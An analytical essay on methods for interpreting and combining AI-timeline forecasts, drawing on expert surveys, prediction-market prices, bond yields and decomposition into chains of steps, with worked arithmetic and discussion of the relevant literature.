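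Other conditions are harder to remove. ESPAI's HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is zero, so LEAP's conversion needs only one multiplication. A slowdown might delay a superhuman AI researcher without preventing it, so the conversion needs another term:

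P(by t) = P(by t, if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by t, if slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 50%. A reader who doesn't know how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is can't do this calculation, and should state the condition along with the date.

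### Bringing an old forecast up to date

ESPAI's 2023 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. It is now December 2026, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. The curve needs adjusting because nearly all of those early dates have passed without HLMI.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures, as the respondents saw them in 2023. HLMI arrives by 2027 in 10 of them and by 2047 in 50. The world has turned out to be one of the 90 in which it didn't arrive early. Among those 90, it arrives by 2047 in 40, so the chance is now 40/90, or 44%. In general, if a milestone hasn't arrived by year s, its chance of arriving by a later year t is

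(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

| HLMI by | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2023 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| As seen from the end of 2026 | 11% | 44% | 78% |

The new median is the year when the old curve reached 55%. A straight line between 2047 and 2110 puts that year at 2057, but the curve bends a lot over those 63 years, and interpolating on the logarithm of the wait gives about 2053. This is close to LEAP's 2057. The four-year gap is almost the same as the three-year gap between the published dates, but this is a coincidence, because the two dates moved later for unrelated reasons.

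The same formula is useful for Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question, where in October 2026 about a quarter of the community's probability was on dates already past. If the milestone definitely hadn't been reached, removing that quarter would move the median from September 2027 to about October 2028. But removing it would be a mistake for users who think a system has already met the criteria, because they still consider those dates possible.

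When a milestone has not happened by the present date, a combined forecast depends on whether the experts' curves are averaged before or after updating on that fact. Suppose one expert gave a milestone a 60% chance by 2026 and 90% by 2035, while another gave 0% and 20%. Their average curve gives 30% and 55%. If the milestone has not happened by 2026, updating the average curve gives (55 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 36%, by 2035. Updating each expert separately gives 75% and 20%, which average to 47.5%. The first method gives a lower number because it counts the missing milestone as evidence against the expert who expected it early, and so gives that expert less weight. That is reasonable if the average curve represents one uncertain person. If the aim is to estimate what the same two experts would say today, each curve should be updated before averaging. ESPAI's published summary has only the average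 curve, so the 2053 figure above gives less weight to the respondents who expected HLMI soonest.

The formula leaves out everything else that has happened since the survey. Time passing without the milestone can only move a forecast later, but real forecasts have mostly moved earlier because news about AI has had a far larger effect than waiting. Updating ESPAI's 2022 curve by one year would have made its median for HLMI slightly later than 2060, but when AI Impacts ran the survey again, the median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

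New results can make a forecast outdated within weeks. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take human experts an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organization METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

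In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. This suggests that ESPAI's respondents would now give earlier dates than 2053, and probably earlier than 2047. It doesn't show how much earlier, because underestimating the next year's software doesn't translate directly into a wrong date for machines doing every task.

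Bayes' rule can account for recent progress. After the update for waiting, HLMI has an 11% chance of arriving by 2031, a 33% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2047, and a 56% chance of arriving later or never. Suppose the progress of the past three years was three times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2031, and twice as likely if it arrives between 2031 and 2047, as it was if HLMI arrives later or never. Multiplying the chances by 3, 2 and 1 and rescaling them to total 100% gives 21%, 43% and 36%, which puts the median at about 2042.

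The 3 and the 2 are invented, and another reader could defend quite different numbers. Still, these fairly modest values more than cancelled the six years that waiting had added. Anyone who publishes a mechanically updated survey should say that it is the 2023 opinion with the expired years removed, because readers could easily mistake it for a current opinion.

Some revisions reflect a change of mind about how hard the milestone is, which a formula that only moves probability along a fixed curve can't represent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder to an earlier date. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI's task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

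### What economists do with the same problem

Economists distinguish fixed-event forecasts, such as monthly forecasts of inflation in 2017, from fixed-horizon forecasts, such as forecasts of inflation over the next twelve months. Only the fixed event gets closer with each survey. ESPAI's "within 20 years" is a fixed horizon, and LEAP's "before 2100" is a fixed event. If two rounds of ESPAI both find a 30% chance within 20 years, the respondents have moved their forecast later, because the second round's 20 years end later.

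A full timeline curve makes it easy to switch between "within a number of years" and "by a given date." In 2023, HLMI within ten years meant by 2033, and a straight line through ESPAI's points gives that a 24% chance. From the end of 2026, it means by 2036, for which the 2023 curve gives 29%. Removing the 10% that the curve assigned to dates before the end of 2026 leaves 19/90, or about 21%.

Economists seldom have a full curve. They often have only a forecast for this calendar year and one for the next. To get a twelve-month forecast, they usually average the two, weighting each by how much of the coming twelve months falls in that year. *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts* (Yetman, 2018) tested this method on American data in which the same people had given both calendar-year and twelve-month forecasts. The method was off by 0.2 to 0.3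 percentage points on average, about a tenth of the inflation rate.

*Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts* (Knüppel and Vladu, 2016) explains why the usual weights perform poorly and derives better ones. By March, a forecast of this year's average inflation depends largely on price changes that have already happened, which are of little use in predicting the year ahead. For growth in prices up to the first quarter of the next year, the usual method gives this year's forecast a weight of 75%, but the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is 4%. Across twelve countries and the euro area, the better weights cut the average squared error by more than half. They also gave a more accurate measure of disagreement among forecasters, which the usual method understates because all forecasters know the same past data.

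The weights don't apply to AI, because they depend on how inflation accumulates from month to month, but the warning about known data does. Shifting ESPAI's curve forward three years, or reading the old curve as if 2024 to 2026 were still open, mixes settled years with unsettled ones. Dividing by 1 − F(s) removes the settled years from a timeline curve.

Whole probability distributions need a different method. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, mix the distributions for this year and next year:

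F(y) = w × F₀(y) + (1 − w) × F₁(y)

where y is a possible value of inflation or growth. They choose w by checking past forecasts against what happened. If the mixture is well calibrated, the outcome should fall below its 10% point a tenth of the time, below its 50% point half of the time, and so on. The weights that come closest to this are the ones they use, and with surveys from 1981 to 2020 they got well-calibrated forecasts of both growth and inflation.

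Their method also allows the outcome being forecast to differ from the survey's definition, because the weights adjust for the mismatch. That would be useful for converting a forecast of Metaculus's "general AI" into a forecast of HLMI. But the method needs a long record of outcomes, and the first arrival of HLMI is a single event. ESPAI's narrower tasks could supply such a record, though only for horizons of a few years.

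Yetman's test would be much easier to copy because it required only people who had answered in both formats, not outcomes. Each ESPAI respondent sees only one format, so the data can't show whether one person's fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers fit on the same curve. Asking a small group both kinds of question, a few weeks apart, would show whether they do.

### Sources that give a single date

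A single estimate is consistent with almost any curve. People often fill in the rest by assuming the same chance of arrival every year. Suppose Maya had published only her 30% by the end of 2035. Over the nine years from now, that is 3.9% a year, which implies 15% by 2030, 61% by 2050 and 95% by 2100. Her actual answers were 10%, 65% and 80%. The assumption fits the middle of her curve fairly well but fits the far end badly, because it makes eventual arrival certain.

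Another option is to borrow the shape of a different forecast's curve. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028, a wait of two and a quarter years. In LEAP's conditional forecast, the wait for a 75% chance is about 1.6 times the wait for a 50% chance. The same ratio would put Kokotajlo's 75% point in late 2029. In Metaculus's forecast for "general AI", the ratio is about 2.5, which would put his 75% point in late 2031. The median alone gives no reason to prefer either shape, so a chart that fills in the curve should show both. Looking for a second published point first is better, and the AI Futures Project publishes some.

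A set of single dates from many people can look like a timeline curve without being one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents in one survey expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. These percentages count people, so it would be a mistake to plot them as a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040. If every respondent had answered "2035, give or take twenty years", the plot would jump from 0% to 100% in 2035, as if everyone were certain. If the dates were the respondents' medians, then 2030 is a fair summary of the typical respondent's median. The 2040 figure means that few respondents had a later median, but someone with a median of 2030 could still see a one-in-three chance that HLMI arrives after 2040.

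## Reading market prices as probabilities

A prediction-market price of 44 cents for a one-dollar contract is usually read as a 44% chance. That reading can be off by a lot, because the price also depends on how boldly people bet and how long their money is tied up.

### From beliefs to a price

Suppose traders disagree, and each puts a fixed sum on whichever side looks underpriced. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price that balances such a market. At 20 cents, a dollar buys five Yes contracts, while a dollar on No buys only one and a quarter. Every Yes needs a matching No, so there has to be four times as much money on No. A price of 20 cents then means that a fifth of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 20%. In symbols,

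π = P(q > π),

where π is the price and q is a trader's belief.

We can't tell from a price of 20 cents how far above or below 20% people's beliefs are. If the people above 20% are certain and everybody else is just under 20%, the average belief is almost 36%. If they are barely over 20% and the rest say zero, it is about 4%. In general, the average can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price in dollars. At 50 cents, that range is 25% to 75%.

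Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, call this a worst case, since few people stake their whole budget on a slight edge. In their main model, traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them bet in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Someone with wealth y buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, and a negative x means selling. Purchases and sales cancel out exactly when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With other common attitudes to risk, the simulated price was usually within a percentage point of the average when beliefs covered a ten-point range. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out or the price was close to 0 or 1.

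They also checked a real market. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush winning cost 55 cents, and 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. In every distribution of beliefs they fitted to those two figures, the average probability of a Bush win was between 54% and 59%.

Market prices are harder to read as probabilities for AGI than for an election. Opinions about AGI vary widely, which is when the model's assumptions matter most. The model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. That is reasonable for a football match, but AGI could also change the value of a trader's job and savings.

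### Money that is tied up for years

Suppose a buyer believes a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and the contract pays at the end of the third year. The buyer could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The most they should pay is

0.50 / 1.05³ = 0.43,

or 43 cents. It is tempting to conclude that market prices are too low and to scale them up, but the same sum applies to the other side. A person who believes 50% will also pay only 43 cents for No, and No costs 43 cents when Yes costs 57. If everybody believes 50%, the price can therefore sit anywhere from 43 to 57 cents without anyone wanting to trade.

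The range is lopsided for unlikely events. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% will buy Yes below about 9 cents, but won't buy No until Yes costs more than 22 cents. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 20 cents for years, because traders who think the probability is only 10% would earn more from a savings account than by buying No.

Interest on open positions reduces the problem. Kalshi, a real-money exchange, began paying it in 2024, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket, its largest rival, introduced a similar reward in 2025, but only on selected long-dated markets. If a platform pays 4% a year on the purchase price, the buyer who thinks the probability is 50% can pay about 48 cents instead of 43. For the person who thinks it is 10%, the range of prices at which trading isn't worthwhile narrows from 9–22 cents to 10–13. Both platforms can change their rates, so a trader who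 buys a 2030 contract is also guessing what future rates will be.

(The three-year sum slightly exaggerates the discount on Yes for most AGI contracts. They pay Yes as soon as the announcement comes, while No holders have to wait for the deadline.)

Fees make the range a bit wider. In Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026, traders had paid only $71 in fees on $78,000 of volume by June 2026, according to the data site Struct. Thin trading was a bigger weakness. The contract had drawn 504 traders, and only about $9,000 was available to trade against, so one determined person could have moved the price. For comparison, The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's newest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

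Gamblers also tend to overpay for long shots, at least at racetracks. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that bold traders would produce this bias, while very cautious traders would underprice long shots. Their data, 1.4 million forecasts from a football contest, show a slight reverse bias, with prices further from 50% than the average belief. So no standard long-shot correction applies to an AGI contract, though the cost of waiting is a separate reason to suspect that low prices are too high.

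Whether a market uses real or play money seems to matter less than one might expect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that in the 2003 round of that football contest, an entry that copied real-money prices and one that copied play-money prices came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. This result may not carry over to AI timelines, because football bets settle within days, while a Manifold user who bets on 2036 has to care about play money for a decade.

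### When a dollar is worth less if you win

A winning bet on AGI pays out in a world that has AGI, where a dollar is worthless if AI has killed everyone and nearly worthless if it has made everyone extremely rich. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they have the same effect on asset prices, so we can't use any price to distinguish them.

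The size of the distortion depends on how much a dollar is worth to the trader in each case. Write m₁ for its value if the milestone arrives and m₀ for its value if it doesn't. A trader with belief p is indifferent between Yes and No at

π = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and who would value a dollar half as much if it did, would pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives. A programmer who also believes 50% but expects to lose their job to AGI would value the dollar more in that world. If it were worth twice as much to them, they would pay up to 67 cents. Nobody knows which kind of trader has more money in these markets.

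### Contracts on AGI, and the curve they imply

Kalshi sells contracts with several deadlines on the same event, and their prices together are more useful for timelines than a single price. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, from the wallet app Solflare, lists one set of these contracts, and *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, from PredictMarketCap, lists another. The last column gives Manski's bounds.

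| Event | Date of price | Deadline | Price of Yes | Possible average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | End of 2026 | 15¢ | 2–28% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | End of 2027 | 26¢ | 7–45% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | End of 2029 | 44¢ | 19–69% |
| Any company announces AGI | 28 March 2026 | 1 April 2028 | 51¢ | 26–76% |
| Any company announces AGI | 28 March 2026 | 1 July 2028 | 48¢ | 23–73% |
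| Any company announces AGI | 28 March 2026 | End of 2028 | 56¢ | 31–81% |
| Any company announces AGI | 28 March 2026 | End of 2029 | 57¢ | 32–82% |
| Any company announces AGI | 28 March 2026 | End of 2030 | 62¢ | 38–86% |

Read as probabilities, the first three prices are points on a timeline curve. Subtracting each price from the next gives an 11% chance that OpenAI's announcement comes in 2027 and an 18% chance that it comes in 2028 or 2029. In each of those three years, the chance is about 13% if the announcement hasn't already come. If that rate continued, the curve would pass 50% late in 2030. The 15% chance for the rest of 2026 is a faster rate, roughly 20% a year, which may mean that the nearest contract was too expensive.

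The other set is inconsistent, because any announcement before April 2028 is also before July 2028, yet the July contract cost less. Someone could have bought July Yes for 48 cents and April No for 49, paying 97 cents for a pair that was certain to return at least a dollar. The profit would have been 3% after a wait of up to two and a quarter years, and a fee of one and a half cents on each contract would have eliminated it. Errors of a few cents can persist for a long time in such markets. A simple correction is to give both dates the average, 49.5%.

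Even after the repair, the curve has a strange shape. It rises to about 50% in two years and then gains only 12 or 13 percentage points by the end of 2030. Perhaps some traders expected an announcement very soon and the others thought companies would avoid making one. Stale prices on the later contracts would produce the same shape.

If the platform pays no interest and traders can earn 5% elsewhere, anyone who puts the probability between 33% and 53% has no reason to trade the 44-cent contract. If the platform pays 4% interest on the position, this waiting range narrows to between 42% and 46%. Kalshi's interest payments are therefore a good reason to take its prices for distant events more seriously than those of a market that pays no interest.

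All of these contracts are about announcements. According to The Information, Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, while Kalshi's price for an announcement by any company passed 50 cents at the April 2028 deadline. The two groups don't necessarily disagree, because a company can announce AGI long before most people would accept the claim, and Manifold's own definitions are disputed. The Kalshi prices are also out of date because they predate September 2026, when NVIDIA's and OpenAI's leaders said publicly that AGI had arrived. Anyone trading since then has had to judge whether such remarks count as an official announcement.

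### Timelines from interest rates

Far more money is at stake in government bonds than in AGI contracts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices already contain a forecast of AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. A standard approximation is

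r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%.

Nobody expects 30% growth to start tomorrow for certain, so the effect on actual bonds would be much smaller. Let q be the chance that doom or bliss makes money worthless before a bond matures in h years. Investors will then pay only 1 − q of what they would otherwise have paid, which raises the bond's yearly yield by about −ln(1 − q)/h. Turning this round gives a timeline curve:

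q = 1 − e^(−h × rise in yield).

| Rise in real yields due to AI | q within 10 years | q within 20 years | q within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 percentage point | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2 percentage points | 18% | 33% | 45% |

The first column is hard to estimate because nobody observes what yields would have been without AI. An error of half a percentage point in that baseline changes the thirty-year probability by well over ten percentage points.

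When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong. Their evidence that growth raises rates comes partly from inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. None of those countries has come close to 30% growth, so applying the result to AI extrapolates far beyond the data.

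Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on saving depends on what the growth consists of. If AI mostly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them, so they have less reason to save. If it leads to new things they badly want, such as a cure for aging, they might save more to afford them. Uncertainty also encourages saving. And some people who fear extinction may keep saving for the futures in which they survive, though in theory they should save less as those futures become less likely.

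Competition for wealth could also affect interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over workers' income and that households will control the AI in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. In that model, interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% beforehand. A year later, Maresca published a different model in which AI progress lowers the rate on safe bonds because the gains go to people who hold risky assets. Since AI can raise or lower interest rates in reasonable models, a low rate is weak evidence for long timelines.

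### What happened to yields when new models came out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so economists have looked at how rates change around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

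They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median for "general AI" moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median moved earlier and showed no significant change around the other 13. So bond investors seem to respond to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted.

If we take the standard theory literally, the average release cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, or their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to put the yearly chance at least that high in November 2022. A chance of 2.93% a year compounds to 59% over thirty years, yet Chow and colleagues were pointing out soon afterwards how low long-term rates were. The growth version isn't much more believable,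 since forecast growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points from perhaps 2%. Something else must explain at least part of the fall.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers one possible explanation: faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the price of insurance against a US default. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save most of what they earn, and their savings push rates down.

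The pattern may also depend on which releases are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added models whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the two roughly cancelled out when pooled. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's date earlier and those that moved it later, which seems to weaken the interpretation that yields were responding to changes in expected timelines.

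Real rates have risen since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate that the long-run US real rate has risen by about one percentage point. If AI were the only cause, that would imply roughly a 1% yearly chance of doom or bliss. But over the three-day windows around model releases, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained. Investors could have learned about AI on other days, so this result doesn't rule out AI as a cause, but it gives no support for reading the rise as an AI forecast.

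Share prices are even harder to use. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, while extinction would make shares worthless. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500 or NVIDIA's shares.

### The milestone behind a bond price

Bonds and shares aren't tied to a specific AI milestone, so Chow and colleagues define one. They count AI as transformative if it pushes world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Bond prices would also respond to smaller changes, and they would respond to HLMI or AGI only to the extent that investors expected it to affect how much people consume or whether they survive. If investors think like the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who considered AGI much more likely than very fast growth, low interest rates are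 compatible with a fair chance of AGI. A curve derived from bond yields is therefore best compared with forecasts of explosive growth or extinction, not with LEAP's 2050 estimate, which is for a different event.

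## Breaking a milestone into smaller questions

A bond investor's view of growth, a LEAP panelist's date for AGI and the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder are answers to different questions. Breaking a milestone into smaller questions, which forecasters call decomposition, can sometimes connect such forecasts. If one source forecasts an early event and another estimates how much that event would change the chance of a later milestone, a reader can combine their numbers into a forecast for the milestone.

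### Scenarios and chains

Suppose a forecasting platform gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will reliably finish software projects that take a person a month. Call this event the indicator. A panel of experts gives a broader milestone a 45% chance of arriving by 2035 if the indicator happens by 2028, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The law of total probability combines these numbers:

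P(milestone) = P(milestone, if indicator) × P(indicator) + P(milestone, if no indicator) × P(no indicator)

That is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 33%.

The same arithmetic can locate a disagreement. Suppose the panel itself gives the indicator only a 30% chance, which makes its own forecast for the milestone 24%, while the platform's users put the milestone at 50%. If the panel adopted the platform's forecast for the indicator, its 24% would rise to 33%, closing nine of the 26 points between them. The other 17 come from different views about what would follow. (Starting from the platform's conditional probabilities would give a somewhat different split.)

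Nobody holds the 33% forecast, and it could be wrong even if both sources' estimates are reasonable. The platform's users might think the indicator is likely because they consider software projects unusually easy for AI. If they are right about that, the indicator is weaker evidence for the broader milestone than the panel assumed.

The rule works for any number of scenarios, as long as they don't overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%. It also works for quantities such as economic growth, using the expected value in each scenario instead of the milestone's probability. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how the number of scenarios affects a forecast's precision. Finer scenarios can be more informative, but each additional one needs another estimate, with its own error.

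A chain is the natural form when a milestone needs several things to happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B)

Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 60% and 80% gives 24%. The 80% has to be the forecaster's estimate for a world where A and B have already happened, which might look different from today's. Each step also has to be necessary, because a chain is the total-probability rule with the "if no indicator" branch set to zero. In the example above, dropping that branch would cut the forecast from 33% to 27%, and a chain of ten steps drops such a branch ten times.

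### When splitting a question improves the answer

The best-known experiments on decomposition are about quantities. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them either to estimate a number directly or to estimate parts that multiply together to give it. The table shows the typical factor by which individual answers were too high or too low.

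| Quantity | Direct guess | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
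| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. For the large quantities, dividing the error factor without decomposition by the error factor with it gives a typical improvement of three- or fourfold, which is large. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, but 20 is the median difference between the two factors.

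The problem about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can go wrong. The calculation started from the US population, which people typically missed by a factor of two, and the other parts were no easier to estimate than the final answer. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so two overestimates of 20% produce one of 44%. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition is worth trying when people are very unsure of the answer, the answer is an extreme number and the parts are easier to judge. Even then, it seems mainly to prevent wild errors. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of the decomposed answers came within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct guesses.

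An AI milestone meets the condition about uncertainty, but its probability must lie between 0 and 1, so it can't be wrong in the way that a guess about wheat can. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports a closer test, in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly and by the total-probability rule. The rule gave more accurate and more consistent answers, apparently because averaging over the branches cancelled random errors and made the probabilities less extreme. Chains tend to make probabilities more extreme, since every extra step pushes the result towards zero.

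*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reports that a search for tests of chains of yes-or-no forecasts found nothing convincing. According to a 2006 review quoted there, splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra work tires people out. The post suggests an experiment that four people could finish in under six hours by sharing 70 forecasts, spending 20 minutes on each, and decomposing a random selection. One reader noted that if decomposition did improve accuracy, the reason may simply be that people who decompose a question think about it for longer.

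### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The clearest example of an AI forecast built from a long chain of steps is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who worked at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI. They estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeed.

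| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
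| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

In the same year, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within twenty years at 35% on average, and the chance of full automation of labor at 12%. The two definitions are too similar to explain a gap this large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who list stages tend to underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded, and that they overlook other routes to the outcome. He says they also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance,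 for a total of about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. One bad forecast doesn't establish a general bias, though, and a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, replied that its top forecasters had used the method all the time.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that most of the ten steps are not separate requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can work with worse robots, so strength in one area compensates for weakness in another. He compared the estimate to adding five random numbers drawn from symmetric distributions. The sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five numbers are above average is only 3%. He later withdrew part of this criticism because the paper does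 allow for AI that computes more efficiently than the brain.

Christiano also thought that "no derailment by war" wasn't really a step, because a war would make AGI slower to build without making it impossible. Sanders answered that the 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and that most wars wouldn't delay it that long. But an estimate that counts events that could delay AGI should also count events that could speed it up. Another commenter proposed three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by expensive early AGI, and a boom in investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for AGI by 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4% to over 14%. Even 1% each gives more than 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events is very reasonable and leads to much higher numbers.

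The authors have a stronger defense against the charge of neglecting conditions. They had assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does, and their estimate would otherwise have been much lower. Sanders also denied that the 0.4% estimate was overconfident, because no single step had a probability below 16% or above 95%. He thought Christiano was more confident than he was, because Christiano expected the algorithms and rapid self-improvement to arrive.

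This last argument is weaker than it seems. Moderate probabilities for the steps can still multiply to a very confident forecast if they all err in the same direction. Raising every step by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 100%, would bring the combined probability to 4.2%, about ten times as high. In a later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors, and errors about AI steps are very likely to be correlated. Someone who underestimates how much AI will help with research will set the probabilities for algorithms, costs and robots all too low. Sanders and Christiano agreed that they disagreed most about how quickly AI would speed up its own development.

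### From measured quantities to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model uses fewer steps and starts from things people can measure. Until August 2026, its main input was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task that AI can complete. The modelers chose the time horizon that an automated coder would need and worked out how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) would produce it. They then projected when an AI company would have that much, which gave them the date.

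A simplified version shows how much the inputs matter. In April 2026, the best model's time horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half. If an automated coder needs a time horizon of three years, at 2,000 working hours a year, the horizon has to double 12 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, that would take until autumn 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both the required horizon and the doubling time in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's new values, one year and four months per doubling, give autumn 2029. The faster doubling accounts for three-quarters of the two-year shift.

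The doubling was faster partly because METR's updated measurements showed a steeper trend, and partly because recent models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. Eli Lifland chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, slightly slower than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's published median was mid-2028, over a year earlier than the simplified calculation gives. The full model allows the time horizon to grow at an accelerating rate, and people disagree strongly about how much acceleration to expect. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count this as a huge weakness. They also doubt whether any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

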